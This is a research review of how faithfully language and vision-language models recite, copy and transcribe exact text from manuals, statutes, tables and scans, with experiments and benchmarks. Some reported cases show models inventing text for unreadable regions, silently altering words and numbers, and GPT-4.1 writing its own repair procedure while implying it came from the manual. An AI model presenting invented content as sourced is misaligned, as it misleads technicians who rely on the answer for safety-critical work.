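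The quoting score rose from 34.9 to 54.5 percent on new questions of the same kind. Simply asking the chat model to rely on Wikipedia raised its score only to 36.2 percent. In a separate experiment, the related base model continued Wikipedia passages, and its score rose from 25.7 to 59.2 percent. Small models can evidently quote more text than they normally do.

Quoting also made the answers somewhat more accurate. Before the training, the model said that LeBron James, who has four MVP awards, had won the most in American basketball. Afterwards it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who has six, in an answer largely in Wikipedia's words. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 percent.

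Zhang and colleagues point out that their score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, and they trained only on Wikipedia. A match from anywhere in the collection also raises the score. If the collection were manuals, "Tighten the bolts to 35 N·m" would count as a quotation as long as some manual contained it, even if the user's manual specified 25. Training of this kind could therefore replace invented values with real values for a different machine.

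### How far the results apply to manuals

No published study appears to have tested how well models recite equipment manuals, technical standards or product labels. The closest evidence comes from tests on statutes, which also have numbered sections, successive versions and wording that must be exact.

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on all 306 of China's national statutes, in 424 dated versions. In one task, the model received the text of a provision and the version of the law, and had to give the provision's number. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8 percent of the time. Across the ten models, accuracy fell by about two thirds when the answer also had to include the right paragraph. When asked to recite a specific version of a law, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave the text of an outdated one. Similar errors with a manual would be finding the right chapter but the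 wrong step, or the right step from an old revision.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. In 2026, Zubaer and colleagues asked 32 models to recite 200 provisions of German law, giving only each law's name and the provision number. This is closer to a user's question than a 50-token prefix is. Models that recited more accurately also wrote much better legal essays (rank correlation 0.92). Zubaer and colleagues caution that this does not show that recall causes the better essays, and generally stronger models may do both well.

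Manuals are probably harder for models to recite than novels or statutes, partly because fewer copies are available. A bestseller or a national law appears on many websites, while the manual for an industrial pump may exist as one PDF, or only behind a customer login. Many of its values will therefore appear in the training data once or not at all, and the once-seen-fact bound predicts errors on such facts. The owner's manual of a popular car may be easier to recite.

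Near-identical editions are another difficulty. Repetition strengthens the wording they share, but the model also learns several competing values for the same sentence. Suppose three editions of the pump manual give 20 N·m and a fourth gives 25. A model that cannot tell the editions apart, and whose probabilities match its training text, will get the shared wording right every time but give the fourth edition's value only one time in four.

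Tables pose two problems that tests on novels don't measure. The earlier words in a novel help a model predict the next one, but one row of a parts table is little help in predicting the part number in the row below, so the model has to have memorized each entry separately. Software that converts a PDF to plain text can also separate the numbers from their labels before training begins.

Further training on a subject does not reliably fix weak recall, and it can make the errors harder to spot. *GRACE* (2026) reports on CLeAR-4B, a small model tuned to answer questions about Canadian law with the relevant statute in its input. With the statute supplied, 19.5 percent of its citations had no support in the text. Without it, the figure was 83.2 percent, but the model still wrote fluent legal prose and included more quoted passages per answer than Qwen3-4B, a general model of similar size (1.4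 against 0.9).

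## Controlled experiments on copying text that the model has been given

When the manual is attached, the model doesn't have to recall the text, but it still copies one token at a time and has to find the right place in the source for each one. To test this step in isolation, researchers put a text in the model's input, ask for an exact copy and compare the copy with the original.

### Copying by position and copying by matching

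*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods a model could use to copy text. A model that copies by position works out that it is about to write, say, the 40th token of the copy and fetches the 40th token of the source. A model that copies by matching takes the last few tokens it has written, finds them in the source and writes whatever follows.

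Matching works as long as the last few tokens occur only once in the source. In a specification table they often don't. Suppose the manual for the made-up pump has this table:

| Location | Bolt | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet flange | M8, zinc-plated | 18 N·m |
| Front cover | M8, zinc-plated | 25 N·m |
| Outlet flange | M10, stainless | 40 N·m |

The model has copied "Inlet flange, M8, zinc-plated" and needs the torque. "M8, zinc-plated" appears in two rows, with 18 after it in one and 25 in the other. If the match lands on the second row, the model writes 25 N·m. In the source, the outlet flange comes straight after "25 N·m", so the model copies that row next:

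| Location | Bolt | Torque |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet flange | M8, zinc-plated | 25 N·m |
| Outlet flange | M10, stainless | 40 N·m |

Because of one wrong match, the copied table gives the wrong torque for the inlet flange and omits the front cover. Every word and number in the copy comes from the manual, so nothing looks out of place. The model would have avoided the error if it had matched a longer stretch of text, going back to "Inlet flange".

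Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have a well-studied mechanism for matching and copying tokens. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, describe it as two attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, called an induction head, finds a position where the recorded token is the same as the one the model has just written, and copies the token at that position.

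Copying by position is harder to learn because the distance to the source varies with the source's length and the number of tokens between it and the copy. If 10 tokens separate them, the model has to look back about 40 places to copy a 30-token table and about 310 to copy a 300-token one. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with a standard position encoding cannot copy every string of 0s and 1s up to five digits long. Two layers are enough, and commercial models have many more, so they could copy by position. Wen and colleagues suggest that training steers them away from it.

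Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy, examined their attention, and found a mixture of both methods. On a string that one model got wrong, its last layer attended to the right place in the source but also, at regular intervals, to wrong places nearby. The positional method failed on strings longer than those in training. For the large commercial models, the only evidence for this explanation is the kinds of text they copy badly.

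### Repetitive text

In June 2026 Wen and colleagues tested five of the strongest models then available: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. In the binary-copy task, each model had to copy a string made of two symbols. One set of strings was designed to be highly repetitive. A program started with one symbol, then repeatedly joined two copies of the string with a random symbol between them, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. These strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols.

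The list-conversion task is closer to ordinary work. The models received 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings, separated by commas, and had to rewrite them as a Python list without changing any value. The readings repeated in a cycle of 2 to 10 values, as they would for a regular vibration. A calibration table in a manual could look similar.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, even though the strings were well within the models' input limits. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50 percent.

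To test the effect of repetition separately from length, Wen and colleagues gave three of the models strings of exactly 1,000 symbols. They filled each string by repeating a block of 4 to 10 symbols, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability p. A block of m symbols stays intact with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. With blocks of four, about 92 percent stay intact if p is 2 percent, but only 41 percent if p is 20 percent. The more blocks stayed intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly, although a person would find the more regular strings easier to copy.

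*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports that leading models that copied random strings accurately failed to copy repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters.

These tests are harsher than most real requests. Manuals rarely contain strings of thousands of 0s and 1s, and in these tests a single error makes the whole copy count as a failure. Wen and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek and Qwen can do before answering, and set Gemini's to low. The same models might do better with more reasoning or with a tool for running programs.

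Veitsman and colleagues used more natural text to test Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion. All of the models perfectly copied spans from scientific papers posted in April 2025. The researchers then tried paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. The models made errors on these, and almost every error began at an ambiguous token, meaning one that appears more than once in the source with different tokens after it. In the pump table, "zinc-plated" is ambiguous in this way. Some errors were brief, but after others the model invented a long run of text and never returned to the source.

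Ordinary prose also contains many ambiguous words, but its grammar and meaning help the model choose the right continuation. When a model copying a battery warning reaches "disconnect the", the context gives many clues that "battery" comes next. Filler text has few such clues, and a column of torque values has hardly any.

The four models copied strings of up to 50 tokens in forward order almost perfectly, even when characters repeated. Models may therefore copy short repetitive texts, such as a three-row table, correctly most of the time. A parts list that runs over several pages carries more risk.

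Models also make errors when they reverse the order of the text they copy. Veitsman and colleagues gave models a list of commit hashes, the long codes that identify saved versions of a program. The Llama models copied the list almost perfectly in its original order but less accurately in reverse. The Qwen models could not do the task at all. Further training made a small model equally good in both directions when no token repeated, but the model still made errors on repeated tokens in strings longer than those it had trained on. Repair manuals often say only that "installation is the reverse of removal", so a mechanic may well ask a model to write out the reversed steps.

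### Long lists of numbers

A model can also fail to copy a long table because it never finishes. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, gave 11 open-weight models lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and asked them to write a Python program containing every number exactly. Haque and colleagues call this transcription, but the models were copying numbers they had been given as text. They ran each of two versions of the prompt about 100 times per model and list length.

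When programs should have contained 100 numbers, 44 percent were complete under one prompt and 39 percent under the other. No program was complete when it should have contained 300 or 500 numbers. Of the programs that should have contained 500 numbers, 57 percent contained none of them.

Errors compound over a long list, as they do over a long procedure, but this alone cannot explain these results. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got all 100 numbers right in every run, about 20,000 numbers in total. If its error rate had stayed that low, it should have completed most of the 300-number lists, but it completed none and included 74 percent of the numbers on average.

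A limit on output length is a likely cause of the missing numbers, because the model's best program contained about 270 numbers in both tests (269 of 300 in one and 271 of 500 in the other). Haque and colleagues also suspect truncation, but they did not analyze the raw outputs and cannot prove it. The strongest models therefore probably copy better than the experiment suggests. Truncated output is still dangerous in practice, because a program with missing numbers can run and a parts list that stops early can look complete.

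The scoring checked only whether each number appeared somewhere in the program, so swapping two numbers would not have lowered the score. In a manual, such a swap could give two bolts each other's torque values.

Errors can also build up when a model edits a document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. If the rate was constant, each interaction corrupted about 1.4 percent of the content that was still intact, which a user could easily miss. Editing is harder than copying, so not all of this is copying error. The result still suggests that a company should not keep its only copy of a procedure in a file that a model regularly rewrites.

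### Finding where a passage ends

In practice, people rarely want a whole document copied. They want one clause, step or table, and the model has to find it and stop in the right place. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, a different group from the one behind Quote-Tuning, built a test of this with four kinds of text:

- clauses from company contracts, which the model had to place in a structured data format
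- passages from biomedical papers, such as the description of a procedure
- blocks of Python code, which the model had to explain briefly and then quote
- randomly generated security keys, which mix letters, digits and symbols

The main experiments used three small models with 4 to 8 billion weights each. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over the three models, before and after further training on examples of each task. It also gives the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model.

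| Text | Small models | Small models after further training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7 | 95.0 | 56.0 |
| Passages from papers | 62.3 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
| Python code | 76.9 | 98.3 | 97.4 |
| Random keys | 54.5 | 81.3 | 99.2 |

The keys have no meaning to guide the model, and the small models got nearly half of them wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got almost all of them right. Long codes are therefore hard mainly for small models, at least when the code does not repeat itself. A part number such as 40-118-B is far shorter than a security key, so a strong model should rarely miscopy one it has correctly located.

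DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse on contracts and papers, which are easier to read but make it harder to tell where a passage starts and ends. The model had to decide whether a clause included its heading, number and subclauses, and a wrong decision counted as an error even if every word was right. The small models improved from 14 to 95 percent on contracts after fewer than 700 training examples, which also suggests that they had mostly misjudged what to include or how to format it. Such misjudgments probably explain why Veitsman and colleagues found perfect copying of scientific papers while Zhang and colleagues did not. A mechanic could have the same problem if a model quotes step 3 exactly but leaves out the caution printed beneath it.

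Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error. In drift, the model replaces a token in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative. One model was copying a random key that contained the letters "IPv", as in the internet standard IPv6, and wrote "Ipv" instead. In an overrun, the model keeps copying past the end of the requested passage. Models also sometimes stopped too early. One model that was asked for a full laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence.

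Both drift and overruns occur where the model is nearly undecided. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Zhang and colleagues measured the margin,

margin = (logit of the next token in the source) − (highest logit of any other token).

If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the copy stays on the source only while the margin is positive. The margin was large for most correctly copied tokens. It was typically just below zero where the model drifted and just above zero where the model overran.

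Even when the source token has a narrow positive margin, the model can miscopy it, because models usually choose randomly among the likelier tokens. With only two candidates, the source token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 99.97 percent for a margin of 8 but only 55 percent for a margin of 0.2. With a margin that small, the same model could copy a torque value correctly in one chat and incorrectly in the next.

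### Changing how the model copies

Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, a position encoding meant to make copying by position easier. Most leading models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), which lets attention depend on the distance between two tokens in a single sequence. 2D-RoPE instead gives each token a row and a column. Each line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. If the source is on one line and the copy is on a later one, each token and its copy are in the same column, or a fixed number of columns apart, however long the source is.

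To compare the two methods, Wen and colleagues trained otherwise identical models from scratch, then trained them further on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. These are the percentages of strings that the largest models, with 1.4 billion weights, copied exactly:

| Approximate length of string | Standard RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 26.8 | 100.0 |
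| 4,000 tokens | 0.0 | 92.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.0 | 61.8 |

The 2D-RoPE model did about as well as the standard one on tests of common-sense reasoning. The strings in the table came from the same kind of data as the training strings. The paper gives conflicting scores for the highly repetitive strings. At the longest length, the same 2D-RoPE model scores 87 percent in the main results and 2 percent in the appendix.

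The method loses most of its advantage without line breaks. Wen and colleagues also tried a version that learns where rows begin. Tables do have line breaks, but unlike single-line strings, they also require the model to find the right row. An entry and its copy are in the same column, but the number of rows between them depends on the length of the table. In the pump example, the model fails to find the right row.

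In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) add a component that can point to a token in the input and copy it, instead of choosing from the whole vocabulary. In one test, the model had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. Adding the component raised the average score from 14 to 99 percent for models whose ordinary attention reached back only 256 tokens, but only from 50 to 55 percent for models that could attend to the whole text. The component makes copying from the source easier, but it can still copy the wrong token, such as a torque value from the wrong row of a table.

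Both designs require training a new model, and the researchers tested them only on models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and control how it produces text. Their program, CopyGen, works in three stages:

1. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the model's output that also appears in the source. If the stretch is at least five tokens long, a small trained network decides whether to start copying.
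2. A second network estimates how many tokens to copy, and CopyGen proposes that much of the source.
3. The original model scores the proposed tokens, and a third network raises or lowers each margin. CopyGen accepts the tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin is not above zero.

CopyGen also copies by matching, but it uses the longest match available. In the pump table, that match would extend back to "Inlet flange" and lead to the right row, as long as the copy was correct up to that point.

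Across the three small models and four kinds of text, CopyGen raised exact matches from 51.9 to 70.3 percent. It also produced text about 15 times as fast, because it can add many tokens at once. Without the third network, the exact-match scores of all three models fell back to about where they had started. A simpler rule that always favored the source helped little, because drift requires a higher margin and an overrun requires a lower one.

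With CopyGen, about 30 percent of the copies still contained an error. Further training on the tasks improved accuracy more, raising exact matches to 91.3 percent, and using both methods gave 95.2 percent. CopyGen may also need examples of the kind of document it will copy. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on papers and code, it did not improve one model's score on contracts. They did not test it on manuals or on any large model. Users of commercial chatbots could not install it, because it requires access to the model's internal scores.

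### Letting a program do the copying

The surest way to avoid copying errors is to have other software do the copying. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that models call a program to copy and paste text, much as they already call a calculator for arithmetic. If a mechanic asks for the bolt torques, the model would write only a reference, such as "pump manual, revision C, table 2". Ordinary software would then look up the table and insert it in the answer, character for character. Haque and colleagues similarly advise programmers to keep the numbers in a separate file and have the model write code that loads it.

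This prevents drift and dropped rows within the inserted passage, but the model can still choose the wrong passage, such as one from revision B or a procedure for a different fault. The software also has to know where the passage ends. As a comparison for CopyGen, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that found the longest match and copied on from there. It got 93 percent of the code blocks right but none of the contract clauses or keys. Manuals are easier to divide up than contracts if the publisher has numbered every step, table and warning, because the model can then refer to a whole unit. The publisher can then also attach each warning to the steps it covers.

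A program can check a model's finished copy against the source, but it needs to check whole rows, not only values. In the faulty pump table, a search for "25 N·m" would succeed because the manual contains that torque. A search for the complete row "Inlet flange, M8, zinc-plated, 25 N·m" would fail and reveal the substitution. Finding the missing front cover takes another test, such as counting the rows. Haque and colleagues recommend checking a list's length and its checksum, a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly change if any character does.

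All of these methods depend on having an accurate text version of the manual. A program that copies from a badly converted PDF will reproduce the conversion errors, and a scanned page has no text to copy until a person or a machine transcribes it.

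## Controlled experiments on reading text from page images

Many older manuals exist only as scans, so a model has to transcribe a page before it can quote it. The model may misread smudged characters, and it may also replace a clearly printed but unusual word with a more likely one without saying so. These substitutions are hard to notice because the result often reads better than the original. The experiments in this section test how well models read words and numbers, not whether they can follow the connections in a drawing.

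### Two ways to read a page

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the older technology. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system from the Chinese company Baidu that works in two stages. The first stage finds the lines of text on the page. The second scales each line to a height of 48 pixels, converts it into a row of features running from left to right, and identifies the characters in parallel, without using earlier characters to choose later ones. The system still gains some knowledge of language, because a second branch acts as an implicit language model during training.

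A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder divides the page into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside text. As the model transcribes the page, each token's probability depends on both the image and the text so far. Some vision-language models, such as Gemini and GPT, are general-purpose, while other, smaller ones specialize in transcribing documents.

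A simplified calculation shows how a model's expectations can override the image. Suppose the last character of a part number could be 8 or B. Its shape favors 8 by 4 to 1, but the other part numbers in the table all end in letters, which favors B by 20 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 5 to 1 for B. On a smudged page, this is a sensible way to combine the evidence, and it helps these models read text that conventional OCR cannot. On a clear page, the shape might favor 8 by thousands to one, far outweighing the other part numbers, so a model that still writes B has given the context too much weight.

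This happens even with very short texts. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that "PULL" became "PULLa" and "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL". The models they tested still output "PULL" and "MOTEL".

### Pages with altered words

Ordinary OCR tests rarely detect silent correction, because the expected word is usually the right one. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, therefore altered some of the words in web texts and rendered each text as a dense but fully legible page. They made 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, and scored each system against the altered text. In English they altered words in three ways, shown here for "standard":

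- scrambling the inner letters: "sdanartd"
- substituting letters that look similar: "stsndord"
- substituting random letters: "xkpmewqi"

Each kind of alteration changed about 5 percent of the characters on a page. The main measure was the word error rate,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number of words on the page. The character error rate is the same calculation with characters, or the edit distance divided by the length of the source. If a system reads "Tighten the bolts to 25 N·m" as "Tighten the bolts to 35 N·m", it gets one of 27 characters and one of six words wrong, so the rates are 3.7 and 16.7 percent. Reading "bolts" as "bolta" gives exactly the same rates.

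Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems. On the English pages, the alterations raised word error rates by at most 0.7 percentage points for the two conventional recognizers, by 0.1 to 3.4 points for the five specialized vision-language models, and by up to 6.9 points for the eight general-purpose models. The table gives more detailed figures for scrambled words, in percent.

| System | Words misread on unaltered pages | Scrambled words misread | Share of those misreadings that restored the original word | Other words misread on the same pages |
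|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (conventional) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (general) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (general) | 0.73 | 3.37 | 24.0 | 2.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 0.40 | 3.95 | 31.3 | 2.93 |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialized) | 0.42 | 4.81 | 58.6 | 3.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B (general) | 1.34 | 10.40 | 46.4 | 7.89 |

The paper's error rates show that its restoration figures must be shares of the misread words, although the paper describes them as shares of all altered words. olmOCR-2-7B misread about 5 percent of the scrambled words and restored the original word in 58.6 percent of those cases, so it silently corrected about 3 percent of all scrambled words.

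Most of the additional errors were in unaltered words. When a page contained scrambled words, olmOCR-2-7B misread the unaltered ones about nine times as often as on clean pages. Unaltered words made up about 93 percent of the text, so they accounted for roughly nine in ten of its errors. A few odd abbreviations in a manual might also cause errors in the ordinary instructions around them.

A model's error rate on clean pages did not predict how well it read the unaltered words on pages that also contained scrambled words. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35 percent of words on clean pages. On the pages with scrambled words, Gemini-3-Flash misread 0.41 percent of the unaltered words and Qwen3.5-4B misread 2.18 percent.

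Lee and colleagues tested when a model restores an altered word to its original spelling by highlighting one word on each of 500 pages and asking Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9 percent of scrambled words and 6.0 percent of words with look-alike letters, but no random strings. Among scrambled words, it restored 8 to 10 percent of those with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It restored words most often when the altered word produced nearly the same internal activity as the original. Some of its layers attended more to a scrambled word than to the original, so the model did not simply overlook the alteration. In about 4 percent of cases it gave an unrelated answer, often a prominent word from elsewhere on the page.

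When Lee and colleagues told two models to transcribe everything exactly and not to correct any words, the additional errors fell by about 30 to 50 percent, though errors on clean pages rose slightly. Using a larger model helped less consistently. Qwen3-VL with 30 billion weights lost almost as much accuracy on scrambled pages as the version with 4 billion, and more than the one with 2 billion.

### When only one character is wrong

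Models do much worse when the alteration is smaller. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduces CHAOS-Bench, a set of pages from academic papers. On each page, two or three words each have one wrong character. The change always produces a meaningless word, and a model gets credit only if that word appears in its output. The best model in the comparison, HunyuanOCR-1.5 itself, kept about 14 percent of the altered words. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports a slightly higher score for a later model.

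By contrast, models in the study by Lee and colleagues transcribed most altered words correctly. The size of the change is a likely reason for the difference. A word with one wrong letter is still very close to a real word, and Qwen3-VL-4B restored words mainly when the alteration had little effect on its internal activity. But the two tests also used different models and page layouts, and CHAOS-Bench counts every failure to reproduce the altered word, including ordinary misreadings.

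In a part number, an error of this size can be dangerous, as the BAC One-Eleven accident showed.

### Low average error can hide invented text

On real scans, which are harder to read than rendered pages, a vision-language model can make fewer errors than conventional OCR but more misleading ones. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of system on noisy microfilm scans of 175 typewritten pages, mostly from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6 with step-by-step reasoning, had a median character error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for the best conventional recognizer, docTR.

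Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models transcribing pages added people to lists of names, even where the text was clear. The models also replaced names of people and countries with others, usually in legible passages. These errors barely affect the character error rate, but they could mislead a historian about who appears in a police file. The models corrected some spelling mistakes and left others, so a reader could not assume that a transcription kept the original spelling.

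The prompt included instructions not to invent text and to mark unreadable passages. Most models still produced plausible words for a region with no readable text, and the words differed between models. docTR misread characters but did not correct spelling in the examples shown.

Qwen 3.6's mean character error rate was 11.2 percent, more than six times its median, because it failed badly on a few documents. Some models skipped large parts of a page or repeated the same text over and over, often after a long row of dots. Manuals use such rows in tables of contents and sometimes in parts lists. Gardella and colleagues did not count how often each kind of error occurred. They tested only models they could run on their own computers, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

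*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two conventional text recognizers on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. Neither type had consistently better average accuracy. Kraken, a conventional recognizer trained on similar books, had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic and tied for the lowest in Greek, while Tesseract, the other conventional recognizer, was worse than most of the vision-language models.

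Heavily altering the letter sequences on rendered pages raised the median character error rate by 11 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the conventional ones. Changing the order of whole words had little effect on either type. The models therefore seem to depend more on familiar spelling than on familiar sentences, which probably makes them less reliable at reading part numbers.

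When a model gets a word wrong, it may still be using the image rather than guessing from language alone. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each token by comparing the token's probability with and without the image. The image contributed less to whole-word substitutions than to confusions of similar characters in olmOCR-2-7B, but more in Qwen3-VL-8B. Two models can make similar mistakes for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

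### Part numbers, abbreviations and unusual values

None of these experiments measured how accurately models transcribe part numbers or torque values. Lee and colleagues altered only words made up entirely of letters, and excluded numbers and codes that mix letters and digits. Conclusions about manuals are therefore partly inference.

In the closest test, *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaced every word on a set of English pages with a random string of two to ten mixed-case letters, such as "qUtjpy". The strings contained no digits. The table gives the precision of five systems in percent.

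| System | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 (conventional) | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| MonkeyOCR 3B | 97.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, smallest image setting | 88.0 | 19.8 |

The conventional recognizer was the least accurate of the first four systems on ordinary text but the most accurate on random letters. MinerU, another conventional system, scored below 10 percent even on ordinary text because its first stage treated the whole page as a single block.

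In the study by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, random strings in English text caused nearly every system fewer errors than the other alterations did. The strings made up only about 4 percent of the words on a page, and the surrounding text was normal. A parts list falls between the two tests because it has long columns of codes next to ordinary descriptions. The models that Liang and colleagues tested are also older, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

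A part number such as 40-118-B may be safer than a misspelled word in one respect, because it does not resemble a dictionary word that the model could change it to. But it does resemble other part numbers, and if the rest of the table lists 40-118-A, the model may write that instead. It could also replace an unusually low torque with a value closer to the rest of the column. Odd abbreviations are closer to what the experiments tested, since they are short and often resemble a real word. For example, a model might complete the "HE" in "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE" to "HEX".

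Models sometimes change numbers when they transcribe a page. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on generated business and technical documents. On a clean page, GLM-OCR, a specialized model, changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370, although it correctly transcribed the same amount in words. Another model read the thickness notation "δ3–δ50" as "53-550". Gemini-3.1-Pro changed a growth figure from +11% to 112% on an unevenly lit version of a page, but read two other versions correctly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

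In the same study, the models' average score, out of 100, was 11.6 points lower on photographs, screenshots and other real captures than on clean images of the same pages. A mechanic who photographs a manual page with a phone is therefore likely to get more errors than someone who uses a clean PDF.

Correcting the transcription afterwards with a language model is unreliable. Karamolegkou and colleagues had a model correct the output of their seven systems without access to the image. Error rates fell significantly for four systems in Greek but rose significantly for six in Arabic. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) warns that this kind of correction fails on serial numbers and alphanumeric codes, because there is no linguistic context to show which character is right.

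### Models can learn to read faithfully

Vision-language models can transcribe text without rewriting it. On the 456 English pages that Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, processed in every version, its word error rate rose by at most 0.23 percentage points when words were odd, a smaller increase than for either conventional recognizer. On Korean pages its rate rose by 1.3 to 2.1 points, so how faithfully it transcribes may depend on the language.

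Training can also greatly reduce the problem. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, on a mixture of ordinary pages and pages with altered words. On altered pages, they rewarded the model for both overall accuracy and reproducing the altered words exactly. The share of altered words it reproduced correctly on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4 to 60 percent, and its score on a general test of document transcription rose from 80 to 91. The study did not test whether the gain extends to part numbers.

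Until a model has passed such a test, running a conventional OCR program on the same scan is a useful check. Gardella and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of system may fail in different places, so combining them could reduce errors. If one outputs 25 N·m and the other 35 N·m, someone needs to check the page. Agreement between the two is more reassuring than agreement between two answers from the same model, but both can misread the same smudged digit.

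## Benchmarks built from real manuals and procedures

Besides accurate copying and transcription, answering a technician's question about a manual requires software to find the right page and the model to choose the step that fits the situation. Some tasks also require the model to combine rules from dozens of sections. Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for each of these problems. Most use real documents, although language models wrote many of the questions.

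### What supplying the facts achieves

Putting the relevant data in a model's input can make a large difference. In *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) asked ten models 200 questions about electric power networks. They wrote the questions themselves instead of taking them from a manual, but 40 are about topology, which manuals also record. For 30 of these, the model had to recall the connections of a standard reference network. The other ten questions listed the connections.

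GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, correctly answered 19 of the 30 recall questions and nine of the other ten. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave it verified connection data for all 40 questions, it correctly answered 29 of the recall questions and all ten of the others. It corrected 11 of its earlier answers and still got right every question it had answered correctly without the data.

Another 40 questions tested whether models notice when the supplied data do not contain the answer. One gave the size of the voltage at each end of a power line and asked which way the power flowed, which cannot be determined from those two figures. Across the ten models, 78 percent of replies to answerable questions were correct, compared with 41 percent of replies to unanswerable ones. Most of the ten were small or old, which lowered the average. GPT-5.4 got 87.5 percent of the 40 unanswerable questions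 right, although the prompt did not say it could decline to answer.

The models averaged 39 percent across all 200 questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 73.5 percent. Many of the questions required long calculations, such as checking whether a network exceeds its voltage limits, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how well models use manuals.

### Finding the right page

In a long manual, a search program has to find the facts before a model can use them. To test their search program for the Cessna 172 manual, Ha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 400 questions, which two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians checked. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the program found the right page.

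| Type of question | Right page ranked first | Right page in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.50 | 95.00 |
| Diagrams | 47.33 | 84.00 |
| Warnings and cautions | 77.50 | 94.50 |
| Specifications | 77.50 | 100.00 |
| All questions | 68.95 | 93.37 |

Diagrams are probably harder to find because they contain few words for the program to match. After the program finds a diagram, the model still has to read it, and other benchmarks such as *Enginuity* test that step.

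One failure shows what can happen when the right page is missing. For a question about removing a VHF radio antenna, the program returned the page after the right one, which has only a drawing of the antenna, and four other wrong pages. GPT-4.1 then wrote a procedure of its own:

| The manual | GPT-4.1's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Set the MASTER switch to OFF. | 1. Disconnect the cable from the base of the antenna. |
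| 2. Remove the four screws and washers. | 2. Remove the screws and washers. |
| 3. Pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect the cable. | 3. Lift off the antenna. |
| | 4. Remove the gasket, if there is one. |
| | 5. Look for remaining hardware and remove it. |

The answer leaves out switching off the power and lists disconnecting the cable before removing the screws. Because it opens with a statement that it is based on the figures provided, a technician might take it for the manual's own procedure.

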